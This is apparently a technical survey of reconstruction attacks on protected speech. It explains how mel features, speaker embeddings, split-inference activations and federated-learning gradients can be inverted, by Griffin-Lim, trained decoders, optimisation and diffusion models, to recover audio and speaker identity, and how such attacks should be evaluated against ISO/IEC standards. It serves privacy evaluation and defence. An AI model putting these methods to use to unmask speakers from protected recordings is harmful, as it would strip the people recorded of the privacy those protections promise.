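# Reconstruction attacks on protected speech and the recovery of speaker identity

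## Protected speech, the attacker and what counts as recovery

A reconstruction attack on protected speech is an attempt to rebuild a recording, or its spectrogram (a picture of sound energy over time and frequency), from the protected representation that a system sends or stores in its place. This representation may be a table of acoustic features, a short vector, an encrypted spectrogram or a voice altered to resemble nobody in particular. Researchers have used the same kind of attack on the fingerprint, face, hand shape and iris records that recognition systems keep. *Reversing the Irreversible* (2024) surveys that work, which is usually called inverse biometrics.

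A rebuilt recording matters because of what someone can learn from it. A copy may be numerically close to the original without revealing who was speaking, while a rough copy may be enough to identify the speaker. Judging either case requires knowing what information the protected representation still contains, what it should hide, and from whom.

### From the waveform to what leaves the device

A three-second recording of speech, sampled 16,000 times a second, is a list of 48,000 numbers in which the speaker's voice, the words, the room and the microphone are mixed together.

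Speech software first cuts the list into short overlapping frames. Rajasekhar, Pohlhausen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Word Error Rate Enough?*, worked with two speech recognisers whose settings are typical: a frame of 25 milliseconds, with a new one starting every 10 milliseconds. At 16,000 samples a second that makes N = 400 samples to a frame, a hop of H = 160 samples, and 298 frames for the whole recording. A Fourier transform then splits each frame m into frequencies k:

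X(m, k) = Σₙ w(n) · x(n + mH) · e^(−2πikn/N)

Here x is the waveform and w is a window that fades each frame in and out. Each X(m, k) is a complex number. Its magnitude gives the strength of that frequency in that frame, and its phase gives the point in the cycle at which the frequency starts. Together these values form the short-time Fourier transform (STFT). The STFT discards almost nothing, so anyone who has both the magnitude and the phase can reconstruct the waveform.

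Most systems then drop the phase, which is half of the numbers, but the overlap between frames makes up for most of the loss. *STFT Phase Retrieval* (2015) proves that when neighbouring frames overlap, the magnitudes alone determine almost every non-vanishing signal up to a "global phase". For real audio, this leaves open only whether the waveform is inverted, which nobody can hear. There are exceptions. In *Algorithmic Implementation of Multi-Window STFT Phase Retrieval*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) construct a case in which magnitudes from a single window do not determine the signal, and note that two suitable windows guarantee uniqueness. A system that relies on the missing phase for privacy cannot count on such exceptions, because ordinary speech is not constructed to be one.

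The next step does discard information. A bank of overlapping triangular filters averages the energy at the 201 frequencies of each frame into about 80 bands, spaced on the mel scale, which roughly matches human hearing. Aalto University's *The cepstrum, mel-cepstrum and mel-frequency cepstral coefficients (MFCCs)*, a chapter of an online textbook, gives the scale as mel(f) = 2595 · log₁₀(1 + f/700), with f in hertz. The step from 200 to 300 Hz is about 119 mel, while the step from 7,000 to 7,100 Hz is only about 15. The bands are therefore narrow at low frequencies, where the resonances that distinguish vowels lie, and wide at high ones. Within a wide band, the separate harmonics of the voice merge into one average. Taking the logarithm of the band energies gives the log-mel spectrogram, which has 298 frames of 80 numbers, or 23,840 numbers in all. One can undo the logarithm but not the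 averaging, because many different fine spectra yield the same 80 averages.

Mel-frequency cepstral coefficients (MFCCs) come from a further step, a discrete cosine transform that rewrites the band energies of each frame as a sum of shapes, from smooth to increasingly wavy. The step is reversible if all the coefficients are kept. Systems usually keep only the first few, which preserves the broad outline of the spectrum but removes the finer ripples and, with them, most direct evidence of pitch. Under the European telecommunications standards for sending speech features from a phone to a server, the phone computes only 13 of 23 possible coefficients (Ramabadran, Sorin and colleagues, 2003, *The ETSI Extended Distributed Speech Recognition (DSR) Standards*). The extended versions of the standards add the pitch period and a voicing label for every 10 milliseconds so that the server can rebuild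 audible speech. *Speech feature extraction and reconstruction* describes a method that rebuilds speech from MFCCs alone, by predicting the pitch and voicing from them. Such prediction is possible because the parts of a human voice vary together, so information that a formula drops may still be guessable from what remains.

A speaker embedding compresses speech far more, with a neural network reducing all the frames of an utterance to a single vector, commonly of a few hundred numbers, however long the utterance was. Engineers train the network to tell speakers apart, so that vectors from one person's recordings are close together and those from different people are far apart. Word order, timing and background noise are of little use for that task, so training tends to remove them, though not necessarily completely. Nautsch, Jiménez and colleagues (2019), in *Preserving privacy in speaker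 and speech characterisation*, observe that a speaker model cannot reproduce the exact speech behind it but can be used to generate speech representative of the speaker.

A system may stop at any of these stages and send or store the result, often after a further step meant to protect it, such as encryption, added noise or smoothing over time. A bank that recognises callers by voice stores an embedding, or a protected form of it, as the customer's template. An anonymiser converts its data back into audio in a different voice and sends that. Devices that jointly train a model may send gradients, the corrections to the model that each device computes from its own recordings.

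### Verification and identification

Speaker verification is the decision whether two recordings come from the same person. Speaker identification is the choice of one person from a known list. Both usually start from the cosine of the angle between two embeddings u and v:

s(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The score runs from −1 to 1 and does not depend on the vectors' lengths. Suppose, for simplicity, that an embedding has only three numbers and that a bank holds templates for Ana (2, 1, 2), Ben (2, −2, 1) and Cleo (−1, 2, 2). Ana calls, and her speech yields (1, 2, 2). Every vector here has length 3, so the denominator is always 9. The call scores 8/9 = 0.89 against Ana's template, 0 against Ben's and 7/9 = 0.78 against Cleo's.

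If the bank accepts any score above 0.6, Ana gets in under her own name, but she would also get in as Cleo. Identification does better here because it takes the highest score and names Ana. If a stranger calls with the embedding (2, −1, −2), the scores are −0.11, 0.44 and −0.89. Verification rejects the stranger under all three names, while identification from a closed list must return a name, and returns Ben. A higher threshold would have stopped Ana from passing as Cleo, but it would also reject Ana on a day when she has a cold. This trade-off is usually summarised by the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where false acceptances and false rejections are equally frequent.

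A similarity score is meaningful only if the same embedding network produced both vectors. Bhatta, King and Bowyer (2025), in *Deep CNN Face Matchers Inherently Support Revocable Biometric Templates*, trained ten copies of the same face-recognition network on the same data with the same settings. The copies were equally accurate, but two photographs of one person, each processed by a different copy, typically scored lower than photographs of two different people processed by a single copy. Separate training runs assign the coordinates of the vector differently, and this applies to voices as well as faces. An attacker who has rebuilt some audio must therefore pass it and the comparison recording through the same network, and use a threshold set for that network.

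### Four secrets

Speech reveals more private information than most speakers would guess. Bäckström (2023), in *Privacy in Speech Technology*, says it can reveal bodily characteristics, health, intoxication, emotion, education, ethnic and political affiliation, the relationship between the people talking, the room and the make of the microphone. Nautsch and colleagues report that software can tell a speaker's sex with near certainty, estimate age with reasonable accuracy, and detect a speaker's native language when they speak a foreign one. For testing, it is useful to sort this information into four secrets. Confidentiality means that someone without permission cannot learn the secret from what they see. Recoverability is how much of the secret a particular attacker or authorised key holder can get back.

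| Secret | Confidentiality: without permission, nobody can… | Recoverability: what to measure |
|---|---|---|
| The exact recording | reproduce the waveform or spectrogram closely | the distance between the rebuilt signal and the original, by a fidelity score such as mean squared error |
| The words | make out what the speaker said | the share of words, or of names and dates, that a listener or recogniser gets right |
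| The speaker's identity | match the material to a person, or to another recording of that person | success at speaker verification or identification |
| Traits such as sex, age or health | infer the trait better than by guessing | a classifier's accuracy, compared with that of a guess |

Every row where guessing is possible should compare the attacker's success rate with the rate expected from guessing. An attacker who is right half the time has recovered nothing if the task is to name the speaker's sex in a balanced group, but has recovered a great deal if the task is to pick the speaker from a list of a hundred people, where guessing would succeed 1% of the time.

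Preventing exact recovery of a recording can still leave its words intelligible. In the extended European standards, the server rebuilds the unvoiced parts of speech with phases from a random-number generator, so the output cannot match the original sample for sample. Ramabadran and colleagues nevertheless found that listeners scored 93.0 on a rhyme test of intelligibility with the rebuilt speech, against 95.7 with the original, and that professional transcribers got about 1% of its words wrong.

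Shuffling does roughly the opposite. In sound shredding, one of the methods that Rajasekhar and colleagues tested, software cuts a recording into blocks and puts them in random order. With half-second blocks, the recogniser Whisper had a word error rate of 102%. This rate is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number spoken, so it can exceed 100%. The study did not test whether the speaker could still be identified. But each block is half a second of unaltered voice, so an embedding that largely ignores word order should lose little when the blocks are shuffled. Anonymisation aims to keep the words and replace the voice. If the replacement voice always matches the speaker's sex, it may hide the speaker's identity but still reveals their sex.

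An average over all words can hide most of an attacker's gains on named entities (people, places, organisations, dates). Rajasekhar and colleagues separately counted how many named entities an attacker recognised at least once in a protected test set. Extra training on speech from the same domain raised the share of ordinary words that the attacker recognised from 59% to 68%, but raised the share of named entities from 38% to 63%.

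Traits and identity also overlap. Bäckström points out that any long-lasting characteristic can help to identify a speaker, and that membership can itself be a secret, because finding someone's voice in an association's recordings reveals that the person belongs to it.

### Irreversibility and unlinkability

ISO/IEC 24745, *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection — Biometric information protection* (2022), is the international standard on protecting biometric records. It sets two privacy requirements that bear directly on reconstruction. The 2022 text is the second edition, and it makes both requirements more explicit than the first edition did in 2011.

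Irreversibility concerns the transform that turns biometric data, such as a recording or the features drawn from it, into a stored reference. It requires that knowledge of the stored reference "cannot be used to determine any information about the generative biometric data", meaning the data that went in. Read literally, this is so strict that a protected template fails even if an attacker can tell only the speaker's sex from it. Other versions of the requirement are weaker. Nautsch and colleagues ask that nobody be able to recover the biometric data without the secret that protects it, and Bhatta and colleagues ask only that reversal be computationally infeasible. The evidence behind a claim that a scheme is "irreversible under ISO/IEC 24745" often concerns a weaker version, so the claim is worth checking.

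Unlinkability means that nobody can link two or more stored references to each other or to the person they came from. A scheme can hide the original vector without providing unlinkability. Suppose two services both protect their embeddings by swapping the first two numbers and changing the sign of the third. Ana's template (2, 1, 2) becomes (1, 2, −2) at the first service, and her later recording (1, 2, 2) becomes (2, 1, −2) at the second. Someone who steals both vectors without knowing the rule cannot read off the originals, but the cosine between the stolen vectors is still 8/9, so the thief can link them. If the second service instead changes only the sign of the first number, its vector is (−1, 2, 2) and the cosine falls to −0.11, so the thief can no longer link the two, at least by cosine.

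Gomez-Barrero, Galbally and colleagues (2023), in *General Framework to Evaluate Unlinkability in Biometric Template Protection Systems*, proposed a measure of unlinkability that works for any protection scheme. Gomez-Barrero (2025), in *ISO/IEC 30136 Performance Testing of Template Protection Schemes*, explains the procedure. The tester enrols the same people in, say, ten simulated applications with different keys, and picks a linkage function, which is any rule that gives a score to a pair of protected templates. The tester then compares the distribution of scores for pairs from the same person with the distribution for pairs from different people. The measure is 0 if the two distributions coincide, which makes the scores useless to the attacker, and 1 if they do not overlap at all. In one example, the measure was 0.02 with well-chosen keys and 0.45 with badly chosen ones.

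ISO/IEC 24745 describes a "pseudonymous identifier" as a protected reference that a system can compare directly and that reveals neither the sample nor its owner. According to a note in the standard, encrypted biometric data does not qualify if the system has to decrypt it before the comparison. Decryption briefly exposes the plain data on the machine that does the comparison, and whoever controls that machine can take it.

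### Specifying the attacker

A claim of confidentiality covers everyone who lacks permission, but no experiment can test every possible attacker. An experiment can set up one attacker and describe it well enough for others to judge. Bäckström recommends a scheme that records the attacker's objective, opportunity (access to the target's speech and knowledge of the protection) and additional resources (other knowledge, data and computing power). For a reconstruction attack, this means specifying five points.

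Attackers differ in what they can observe. A thief with a copy of the template database sees every stored vector. An eavesdropper on the network sees the features of one call, and an outsider with an account may see only the decision or match score that the system returns.

Attackers differ in how much they know about the protection method. An ignorant attacker applies ready-made tools to the protected material as if it were ordinary speech, while an informed attacker knows the method and its settings and trains an attack against it. The VoicePrivacy challenge, a public contest in voice anonymisation, grades its attackers in much the same way.

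Gomez-Barrero sets out the threat models in ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Performance testing of biometric template protection schemes* (2018), the testing standard for template protection, which is now under revision. The models differ in what the attacker has and knows, including the key, if there is one. The naive attacker has protected templates and can run the system only as a black box. The "collision" attacker has large databases and a system that produces similar identifiers. The general attacker knows everything about how the system works. In the weakest version of this model the key is secret, in the next the attacker can also submit chosen inputs and study the results, and in the strongest the attacker has the key.

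Most learned reconstruction attacks need paired data for training, meaning recordings together with their protected versions. When the protection method has no key, anyone who knows the method can make as many pairs as they like by running public speech through it. If the method uses a secret key, the attacker needs a leak or a way to have the system process speech of the attacker's choosing. An experiment that gives its attacker 10,000 pairs made under the victim's own key therefore makes a strong assumption about the attacker's access.

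Finally, the attacker needs labelled recordings of the target to put a name to the voice. Without them, even a flawless reconstruction only lets the attacker group recordings by speaker. Labelled recordings of a politician or podcaster are easy to find online. They are harder to find for most private people, though a voicemail greeting or a video of a wedding speech may be enough.

### Kerckhoffs's principle and the limits of a test

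In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. The same principle suits speech protection, because the software sits on millions of devices, where anyone patient enough can take it apart, and the method is often published. Designers should therefore assume from the start that the attacker knows how the system works. Many speech methods, including feature extraction and smoothing, have no key, so under Kerckhoffs's principle nothing about them is secret, and any protection they give must come from the information they destroy.

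Rajasekhar and colleagues show how much this matters. They protected speech by smoothing its spectrum over time, then had three versions of the same speech recogniser transcribe 1,842 protected recordings. The first version was ready-made, the second had been trained on speech protected in the same way, and the third had been trained further on protected speech from the same domain as the test recordings. On unprotected speech, the ready-made version had a word error rate of 24.5%.

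| Smoothing | Ready-made | Trained on the protection | Trained on the protection and the domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 ms | 99.8% | 60.4% | 41.3% |
| 250 ms | 104.3% | 106.9% | 78.7% |
| 375 ms | 101.7% | 123.4% | 97.4% |
| 500 ms | 104.8% | 126.4% | 112.5% |

With 125 milliseconds of smoothing, the attacker in the third column recovers more than half of the words after training on a single graphics card, although the first column alone would suggest complete protection. At 250 milliseconds, the attacker who trained on the protection at first did slightly worse than the ready-made program, but further training cut the error by 28 points. A tester who stopped before that further training might have concluded that knowing the method didn't help.

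A successful attack proves that the secret leaks, whereas a failed one proves only that this attacker, with this data and this much training, did not recover it. Gomez-Barrero likewise notes that robustness against one linkage function does not imply robustness against all of them. A mathematical proof can cover every attacker within a stated limit on computing power, and the 2018 testing standard allows such proofs alongside experiments. These proofs are routine for ciphers but much harder to produce for spectrograms and embeddings, because neighbouring values in biometric data depend on one another in ways that violate the standard cryptographic assumptions. Gomez-Barrero knows of no general method for accounting for this dependence.

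Attackers' tools also keep improving after a protection method has been tested. *Speaker Verification with Speech-Aware LLMs* (2026) reports that the equal error rate on one standard set of celebrity interviews fell from 8.8% with i-vectors, an early kind of embedding, to 0.8% with the neural network ECAPA-TDNN. Such networks can also be trained without speaker labels. In *Self-Supervised Learning for Speaker Recognition* (2026), an ECAPA-TDNN trained this way reached 2.82% on the same test, against 1.34% for one trained with labels. Because customers cannot change their voices as they would a stolen password, a database of protected speech that leaks today can still be attacked with later verifiers.

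## How audio is rebuilt from features, embeddings and gradients

There are four main ways to rebuild audio from a protected representation. Signal processing alone can turn a log-mel spectrogram back into sound. If the representation is a neural network's output, an attacker can train a second network to reverse the first, or search for an input that produces the same output. An attacker can also use a generative model, which has learned what audio is like from many recordings, to supply detail that the representation lacks. Real attacks often combine these methods, and many end with signal processing because a rebuilt spectrogram has to be converted to a waveform before anyone can listen to it.

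### Inverting the mel filters and estimating the phase

The attacker first estimates the frequency detail that the mel filters averaged away, and then the missing phase. This requires only the mel spectrogram and the settings used to compute it: the sampling rate, frame length, hop length and number of bands.

After undoing the logarithm, the attacker has 80 band energies for each frame, y, and wants the energies p at 201 frequencies. The filter bank is a known matrix M with 80 rows and 201 columns, so y = Mp. Many sets of energies satisfy this equation, and software looks for one that fits and contains no negative values:

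p̂ = argmin ‖Mp − y‖², with every p ≥ 0

Suppose a band gives equal weight to four frequencies and their average energy is 5. Energies of 5, 5, 5 and 5 fit, and so do 20, 0, 0 and 0, but the first set sounds like a hiss and the second like a clear tone. A solver that minimizes the sum of squares returns the even spread, whose sum is 100 rather than 400, so the upper harmonics of a voice blur into noise. The blurring is less severe at low frequencies, where a band covers only one or two of the 201 frequencies instead of about a dozen.

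For the phase, the standard tool is an algorithm that Daniel Griffin and Jae Lim published in 1984. Let A be the estimated magnitudes, which are the square roots of the energies in p̂. The algorithm starts from random phases φ₀ and repeats four steps:

1. Combine A with the current phases and convert each frame back into a short piece of waveform.
2. Join the overlapping pieces into one waveform, taking a weighted average wherever they overlap.
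3. Compute the STFT of that waveform.
4. Keep the phases of the new STFT, discard its magnitudes and put A back in their place.

In symbols, iteration j computes

xⱼ = ISTFT(A · e^(iφⱼ)), then φⱼ₊₁ = angle(STFT(xⱼ))

where ISTFT stands for the first two steps. The overlap makes this work. With frames of 400 samples and a hop of 160, each sample lies in two or three frames, and random phases give it a different value in each. Averaging leaves a single value, and the phases of the averaged waveform fit together a little better than the ones before. Griffin and Lim proved that the squared difference between A and the magnitudes of xⱼ never grows from one iteration to the next.

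The difference can still settle well above zero. This search may not find the right signal, even though STFT magnitudes determine almost every signal, and A is itself an estimate that may match no real waveform exactly. The resulting speech is usually intelligible but sounds hollow and metallic. Many systems now use a neural vocoder instead, a network trained to turn mel spectrograms into waveforms. Its output sounds much better, partly because the network has learned what voices are usually like.

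### Training a decoder on paired data

Signal processing is no help when nobody has a formula for the inverse. In split recognition, also known as collaborative inference, a phone runs the first layers of a neural network and sends their output, the intermediate features, to a server that runs the rest. An attacker with paired data can learn the way back. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Model Inversion Attacks*, a survey that deals mostly with images, give the usual objective. For recordings xᵢ with features zᵢ, the attacker trains a decoder g with adjustable weights φ:

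φ̂ = argmin Σᵢ ‖g(zᵢ; φ) − xᵢ‖²

The attacker runs public speech through the phone's part of the network to get pairs of features and audio for training a decoder. Once trained, the decoder rebuilds audio from each stolen set of features in one quick pass.

An attacker who can run the phone's network does not need to know its weights. Comanducci and colleagues (2021), in *Reconstructing Speech from CNN Embeddings*, rebuilt speech under this "black-box" condition from the intermediate embeddings of a pre-trained network. They scored the result by the word error rate of an off-the-shelf recogniser, which measures how well the words were recovered but does not test whether the speaker's identity was. For attackers who cannot run the network, Zhou and colleagues describe attacks that first train a stand-in for the client's layers. They also describe a more aggressive attack on systems that are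 still in training, in which a malicious server returns forged gradients. These steer the phone's network towards features that the attacker can already decode, although a client that checks the training may detect the attack.

The decoder with the lowest expected squared error returns the average of all the recordings that fit the features, weighted by their probability. Suppose the features show that a voice has a harmonic at either 200 or 240 Hz, with equal probability. If the energies at the two frequencies are written as a pair, the truth is either (1, 0) or (0, 1). A decoder that picks one has an error of 0 when right and 2 when wrong, which averages to 1. A decoder that always returns (0.5, 0.5) has an error of 0.5 every time. Training therefore pushes the decoder towards the blend, a sound with two weak pitches that matches neither possible voice.

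### Searching for an input that matches

An attacker who has the encoder f, the network that produced the features, can do without a decoder. The attacker starts with a candidate input, often random noise, and changes it until its features match the observed features z. Zhou and colleagues write the objective in a form equivalent to

x̂ = argmin ‖f(x) − z‖² + λR(x)

when squared distance measures the mismatch. At each step the attacker runs the candidate through the encoder, measures the distance to z, and computes how a small change to each number in the candidate would alter that distance. The attacker then nudges all the numbers in the direction that reduces it. This is the same calculation that trains a neural network, except that the weights stay fixed and the input changes.

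R(x) is a penalty on implausible candidates, and λ sets its weight. *Revisiting the Privacy Risks of Split Inference* (2025) credits rMLE as the first attack of this type on split systems. rMLE penalised total variation, the sum of the differences between neighbouring pixels. The equivalent for a spectrogram penalises abrupt jumps between neighbouring times and frequencies.

The penalty matters because the attacker does not have the original recording, so the objective cannot include a comparison with it, and audio that matches the features perfectly can still sound quite different from the original. Zhou and colleagues note that on deep networks, searching over raw pixels tends to produce images that the network scores highly but that have no visible meaning. The risk of a poor match is greatest when the representation is small. A speaker embedding is nearly the same for many sentences by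 one person, so matching it cannot reveal which sentence the person spoke, though it may be enough to attack a stored voice template.

Searching takes less work than training a decoder if the attacker wants only a few recordings, because the attacker doesn't have to collect training pairs. But each recording needs a new search, and the method usually requires the encoder's weights. Without them, the attacker must estimate the effect of each change by querying the system repeatedly.

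### Recovering recordings from gradients

In federated learning, devices that train a shared model try to keep their recordings private by sending a server only gradients.

The gradients of a single artificial neuron can reveal its input. The neuron's output is w · x + b, where x is the input, w the weights and b a constant known as the bias. If δ is the rate at which the training error changes with that output, the gradient for the weights is δx and the gradient for the bias is δ. For an input of (2, 5) and δ = 0.1, the device sends (0.2, 0.5) and 0.1. Dividing the first by the second gives (2, 5), the exact input. This division no longer works when the gradients are averaged over several recordings. If the device also processes (4, 1), for which δ is 0.3, the averaged gradients are (0.7, 0.4) and 0.2. The division then gives (3.5, 2), which is neither input.

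For networks that start with other kinds of layer, attackers search instead. They adjust a candidate spectrogram M until its gradients match the ones that the device sent, summed over the layers l of the model:

M̂ = argmin Σₗ ‖∇Wₗ(M) − ∇Wₗ‖²

Zeng and Rudzicz (2025) note in *How to Recover Long Audio Sequences Through Gradient Inversion Attack* that earlier attacks on audio worked only on short clips, typically about a second long, because the search fails to converge when the spectrogram is large. At their settings of 128 mel bands and a hop of 512 samples, the spectrogram of one second of speech sampled at 16 kHz has about 4,100 unknown values, and that of 35 seconds has about 140,000.

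The attack divides the spectrogram into segments. The attacker first works out the spectrogram's height and width from the gradients of the model's first layer. The attacker then chooses a segment width that divides the spectrogram evenly, fills each segment with random values and optimises all the segments in parallel. Finally, the attacker puts the segments back in order, inverts the mel scale, runs Griffin-Lim and filters out high-frequency artefacts. The attacker knows the model's architecture and sees the gradients, so it could reasonably be the server that coordinates the training. That server also has the current weights, which the attacker needs to compute a candidate's gradients.

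Zeng and Rudzicz tested the attack on recordings from five public collections. When a gradient came from a single recording, the cosine similarity between the original and rebuilt mel spectrograms averaged between 0.961 and 0.991. On one-word commands it was 0.991, compared with 0.632 for an earlier attack by Li and colleagues. The longest recovered clip lasted 139 seconds and had a similarity of 0.992.

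The tests of wording and speaker identity covered only recordings recovered in batches, where one gradient combines up to 32 clips. The speech recogniser Whisper transcribed the original and recovered versions of the longer recordings to give a word error rate, and the speaker network ECAPA-TDNN compared the voices.

| Collection and batch size | Spectrogram similarity, single clip | Spectrogram similarity, batch | Word error rate, batch | Speaker similarity, batch |
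|---|---|---|---|---|
| AudioMNIST (spoken digits), 32 | 0.982 | 0.989 | not reported | 0.664 |
| Speech Commands (single words), 32 | 0.991 | 0.995 | not reported | 0.359 |
| Common Voice (longer speech), 16 | 0.989 | 0.993 | 18.9% | 0.522 |
| LibriSpeech (audiobooks), 16 | 0.985 | 0.980 | 40.9% | 0.230 |

The reconstructed spectrograms are almost equally close to the originals in every row, but speaker similarity falls by almost two thirds from the best row to the worst. It is unclear how much identity a score of 0.230 represents, because Zeng and Rudzicz give no scores for pairs of different speakers. They also give no score for original spectrograms put through the same mel inversion and Griffin-Lim, which would separate the damage done by the conversion from errors in the attack.

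They also report a mean probability that both recordings come from the same speaker, which ranges from 0.612 for LibriSpeech to 0.790 for AudioMNIST. These probabilities appear to be the mean speaker similarities on a different scale, since all four agree to within 0.003 with 1/(1 + e^(−2s)), where s is the mean similarity. On that scale, a similarity of zero becomes 0.50 and two identical recordings get only 0.88, so the figures look more encouraging than they are.

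The figures reported for the longest clip also look inconsistent. Its signal-to-noise ratio is 40.1 decibels, and the mean squared error between the waveforms is 0.023. If samples lie between −1 and 1, as is usual, that ratio allows a mean squared error of at most 0.0001, so the two numbers probably describe different things.

The batch results have a more serious problem, because the printed objective includes a term that compares the candidate with the true spectrogram, which a real attacker does not have. It also computes the observed gradients from segments the attacker chose, whereas a real device would compute them from whatever it trained on. If the experiments followed this formula, the batch figures overstate what an attacker could achieve. The objective for single recordings does not use the true spectrogram, but those recordings have no speaker scores.

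### Filling the gaps with a generative model

Where the protected representation is ambiguous, a generative model returns one sharp possibility rather than the blur produced by a decoder trained on squared error. The usual choice is a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from data. The attacker starts from pure noise and has the model clean it in many small steps, supplying the protected representation at each step (called conditioning) so that the resulting audio fits it.

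In *How Much Audio Is Left in an Embedding?*, Glytsos and McFee (2026) used this method to compare four audio networks. VGGish and ConvNeXt classify sounds, CLAP matches audio with written descriptions, and EnCodec compresses audio so that its own decoder can restore it. Glytsos and McFee left the networks' weights unchanged and tried to rebuild five-second stereo clips from their outputs.

They started every decoder from the same pre-trained generator, Stable Audio Open, which normally makes audio from a text prompt. In place of the text they fed in the audio representation e, through one newly trained layer. The generator works on a compressed version z₀ of the audio. Training mixes z₀ with random noise ε to give zₜ = αz₀ + σε, where α² + σ² = 1, and the network f learns to predict v = αε − σz₀ by minimising

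‖f(zₜ, t, e) − v‖²

If the model predicts v correctly, the clean audio is z₀ = αzₜ − σv. Glytsos and McFee also let each moment of the output use only the parts of the representation no more than a fifth of the clip's length away, so that the start of a clip could not draw on the end. For each representation, they trained on 219,810 tracks from the Million Song Dataset, which took about 36 hours on four graphics cards.

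The test set had 26,367 tracks by artists who did not appear in training. For each rebuilt clip, Glytsos and McFee ranked all the originals by similarity and noted whether the true source came first or in the top ten. Random ranking would put it first 0.004% of the time. They also had a music tagger choose ten labels for each original and each reconstruction, and counted how many labels the two shared.

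| Representation | Numbers per five-second clip | Source ranked first | Source in top ten | Shared labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGGish | about 800 | 0.4% | 2.1% | 73.3% |
| CLAP, one vector for the clip | 512 | 0.6% | 3.4% | 75.1% |
| CLAP, one vector per second | 2,560 | 2.4% | 9.1% | 77.1% |
| ConvNeXt, frequencies averaged | about 12,700 | 9.4% | 20.1% | 79.9% |
| ConvNeXt, frequencies kept | about 89,000 | 35.2% | 53.9% | 81.2% |
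| EnCodec | 96,000 | 89.4% | 91.3% | 84.7% |
| EnCodec with its own decoder | 96,000 | 100% | 100% | 90.9% |

Even VGGish's output, which has only 128 coarse values for each second or so of audio, identified the right track about a hundred times as often as guessing. The cleanest comparisons are within a single network. Keeping one CLAP vector per second instead of one for the whole clip quadrupled the share of sources ranked first, and keeping ConvNeXt's seven frequency positions instead of averaging them nearly quadrupled it. The size of the output alone explains much less. ConvNeXt's fuller output has almost as many numbers as EnCodec's but identified the right source less than half as often. This may be because ConvNeXt was trained to label sounds and EnCodec to reconstruct them, although the two also differ in architecture and training data.

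The shared labels changed far less than the retrieval rate. Reconstructions from VGGish or CLAP often had the right instruments and texture but the wrong notes or timing. Spectral distance also changed little, falling from 0.21 for VGGish to 0.18 for the fuller ConvNeXt output, while the share of sources ranked first rose from 0.4% to 35.2%.

These results don't measure speaker recovery directly. Glytsos and McFee removed the vocals from every track before testing because Stable Audio Open was trained on instrumental music and sound effects. How well a network preserves a melody may not predict how well it preserves a voice.

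Split systems are an obvious target for the same approach. *DIA Diffusion based Inverse Network Attack on Collaborative Inference* (2024) explains that simple decoders work poorly on features from deeper layers, and uses a conditional diffusion model to generate the lost image information. In 2025, Zhang and colleagues applied generative inversion to audio with InverCRS, an attack on collaborative recognition systems. Glytsos and McFee cite it as a recent example of recovering audio from intermediate activations.

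### Invented voices and failed decoders

The detail that a generative model adds comes from its prior, meaning its learned expectation of what audio is like. Bayes' rule shows how the prior and the evidence combine:

p(x | e) ∝ p(e | x) · p(x)

Here p(e | x) measures how well a recording x explains the representation e, and p(x) is the prior. Suppose a representation of a woman's speech preserves only the words, her sex and a rough pitch. Thousands of women could have produced it. A well-trained model will generate a voice that fits, with natural breath, resonance and accent. The result may sound like a real person on a good telephone line, but the features that would distinguish the speaker from the other women come from the training data. The voice may resemble someone in that data or nobody at all.

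Zhou and colleagues list related failures in attacks on images, including priors that do not cover the private identities and reconstructions that are realistic but unrepresentative of the training data. A speech generator may make the same error by replacing a speaker's accent with a more common one if that accent is rare in the generator's own training data.

To check whether a representation determines the voice, a tester can run the reconstruction model on it several times with different starting noise. If the voice changes between runs, the representation does not determine it. A consistent voice is weaker evidence that the representation does, because the model may use a default voice when it lacks information. The tester should therefore also run the model on representations from many people and check whether the output voices differ in the same way as the speakers' voices.

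A failed reconstruction does not prove that the information is gone. EnCodec's representation held enough information for its own decoder to rebuild every clip so that it could be traced to its source. The shared decoder failed to use that information for about 2,800 of the 26,367 clips, although it received almost the same input, lacking only a value for overall scale.

Defences can also seem effective because they hide private detail from one kind of decoder without removing it. In *Measuring Data Reconstruction Defenses in Collaborative Inference Systems*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2022) studied image networks whose features were protected by added noise, random deletion or training against a decoder. Their attacker trained an unprotected copy of the network on similar data and ran the same images through both versions. Another network then learned to turn protected features into clean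 ones, which a decoder used to reconstruct the images. They report a 74.2% improvement over the ordinary decoder attack.

Ren, He and colleagues (2026) argue generally in *What Your Features Reveal* that weak reconstructions make it hard to judge how much a system leaks. An alternative is to measure the information directly. Xia, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Insights in Model Inversion Robustness and Conditional Entropy Maximization*, use conditional entropy, the uncertainty about the input that remains once someone has seen the features. For speech, the relevant quantity would be H(S | Z), the uncertainty about the speaker S given the representation Z. No decoder can reduce it, because processing Z cannot add information about who spoke. However, it is difficult to estimate when Z contains thousands of interdependent numbers, and an estimate that relies on a trained network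 can fail for the same reasons as a decoder.

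## Scoring a reconstruction with MSE, MAE and PSNR

Most studies compare the waveform or spectrogram an attack produces with the original, value by value. The three usual scores, MSE, MAE and PSNR, come from signal processing, where engineers use them to measure how much a compressed or noisy copy differs from its source. They are quick to compute and need no trained model, but they measure only fidelity to the original.

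### The three formulas

Let x₁, …, x_N be the values of the original and y₁, …, y_N those of the reconstruction. They may be waveform samples or the cells of a spectrogram. The mean squared error, mean absolute error and peak signal-to-noise ratio are

MSE = (1/N) Σᵢ (xᵢ − yᵢ)²

MAE = (1/N) Σᵢ |xᵢ − yᵢ|

PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(peak² / MSE)

where the peak is the largest value the signal can take. PSNR is in decibels, and higher is closer. At a peak of 1, an MSE of 0.01 gives 20 dB and an MSE of 0.001 gives 30 dB, and halving the MSE adds 3 dB. Since the formula contains nothing but the peak and the MSE, a table that lists both scores for one recording at a fixed peak gives the same result twice. Wang and Bovik (2009), in *Mean Squared Error*, note that PSNR helps with signals of different ranges but otherwise "contains no new information relative to the MSE".

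Comparing MAE with MSE shows how concentrated the error is. If one reconstruction is wrong by 0.1 at every sample, it might sound like a steady hiss. If another is wrong by 1 at 1% of its samples and perfect elsewhere, it might sound like a series of loud clicks. Both have an MSE of 0.01 and a PSNR of 20 dB at peak 1, but the MAE is 0.1 for the hiss and 0.01 for the clicks. MAE cannot exceed the square root of the MSE, and the further it falls below that, the more the error is concentrated in a few samples.

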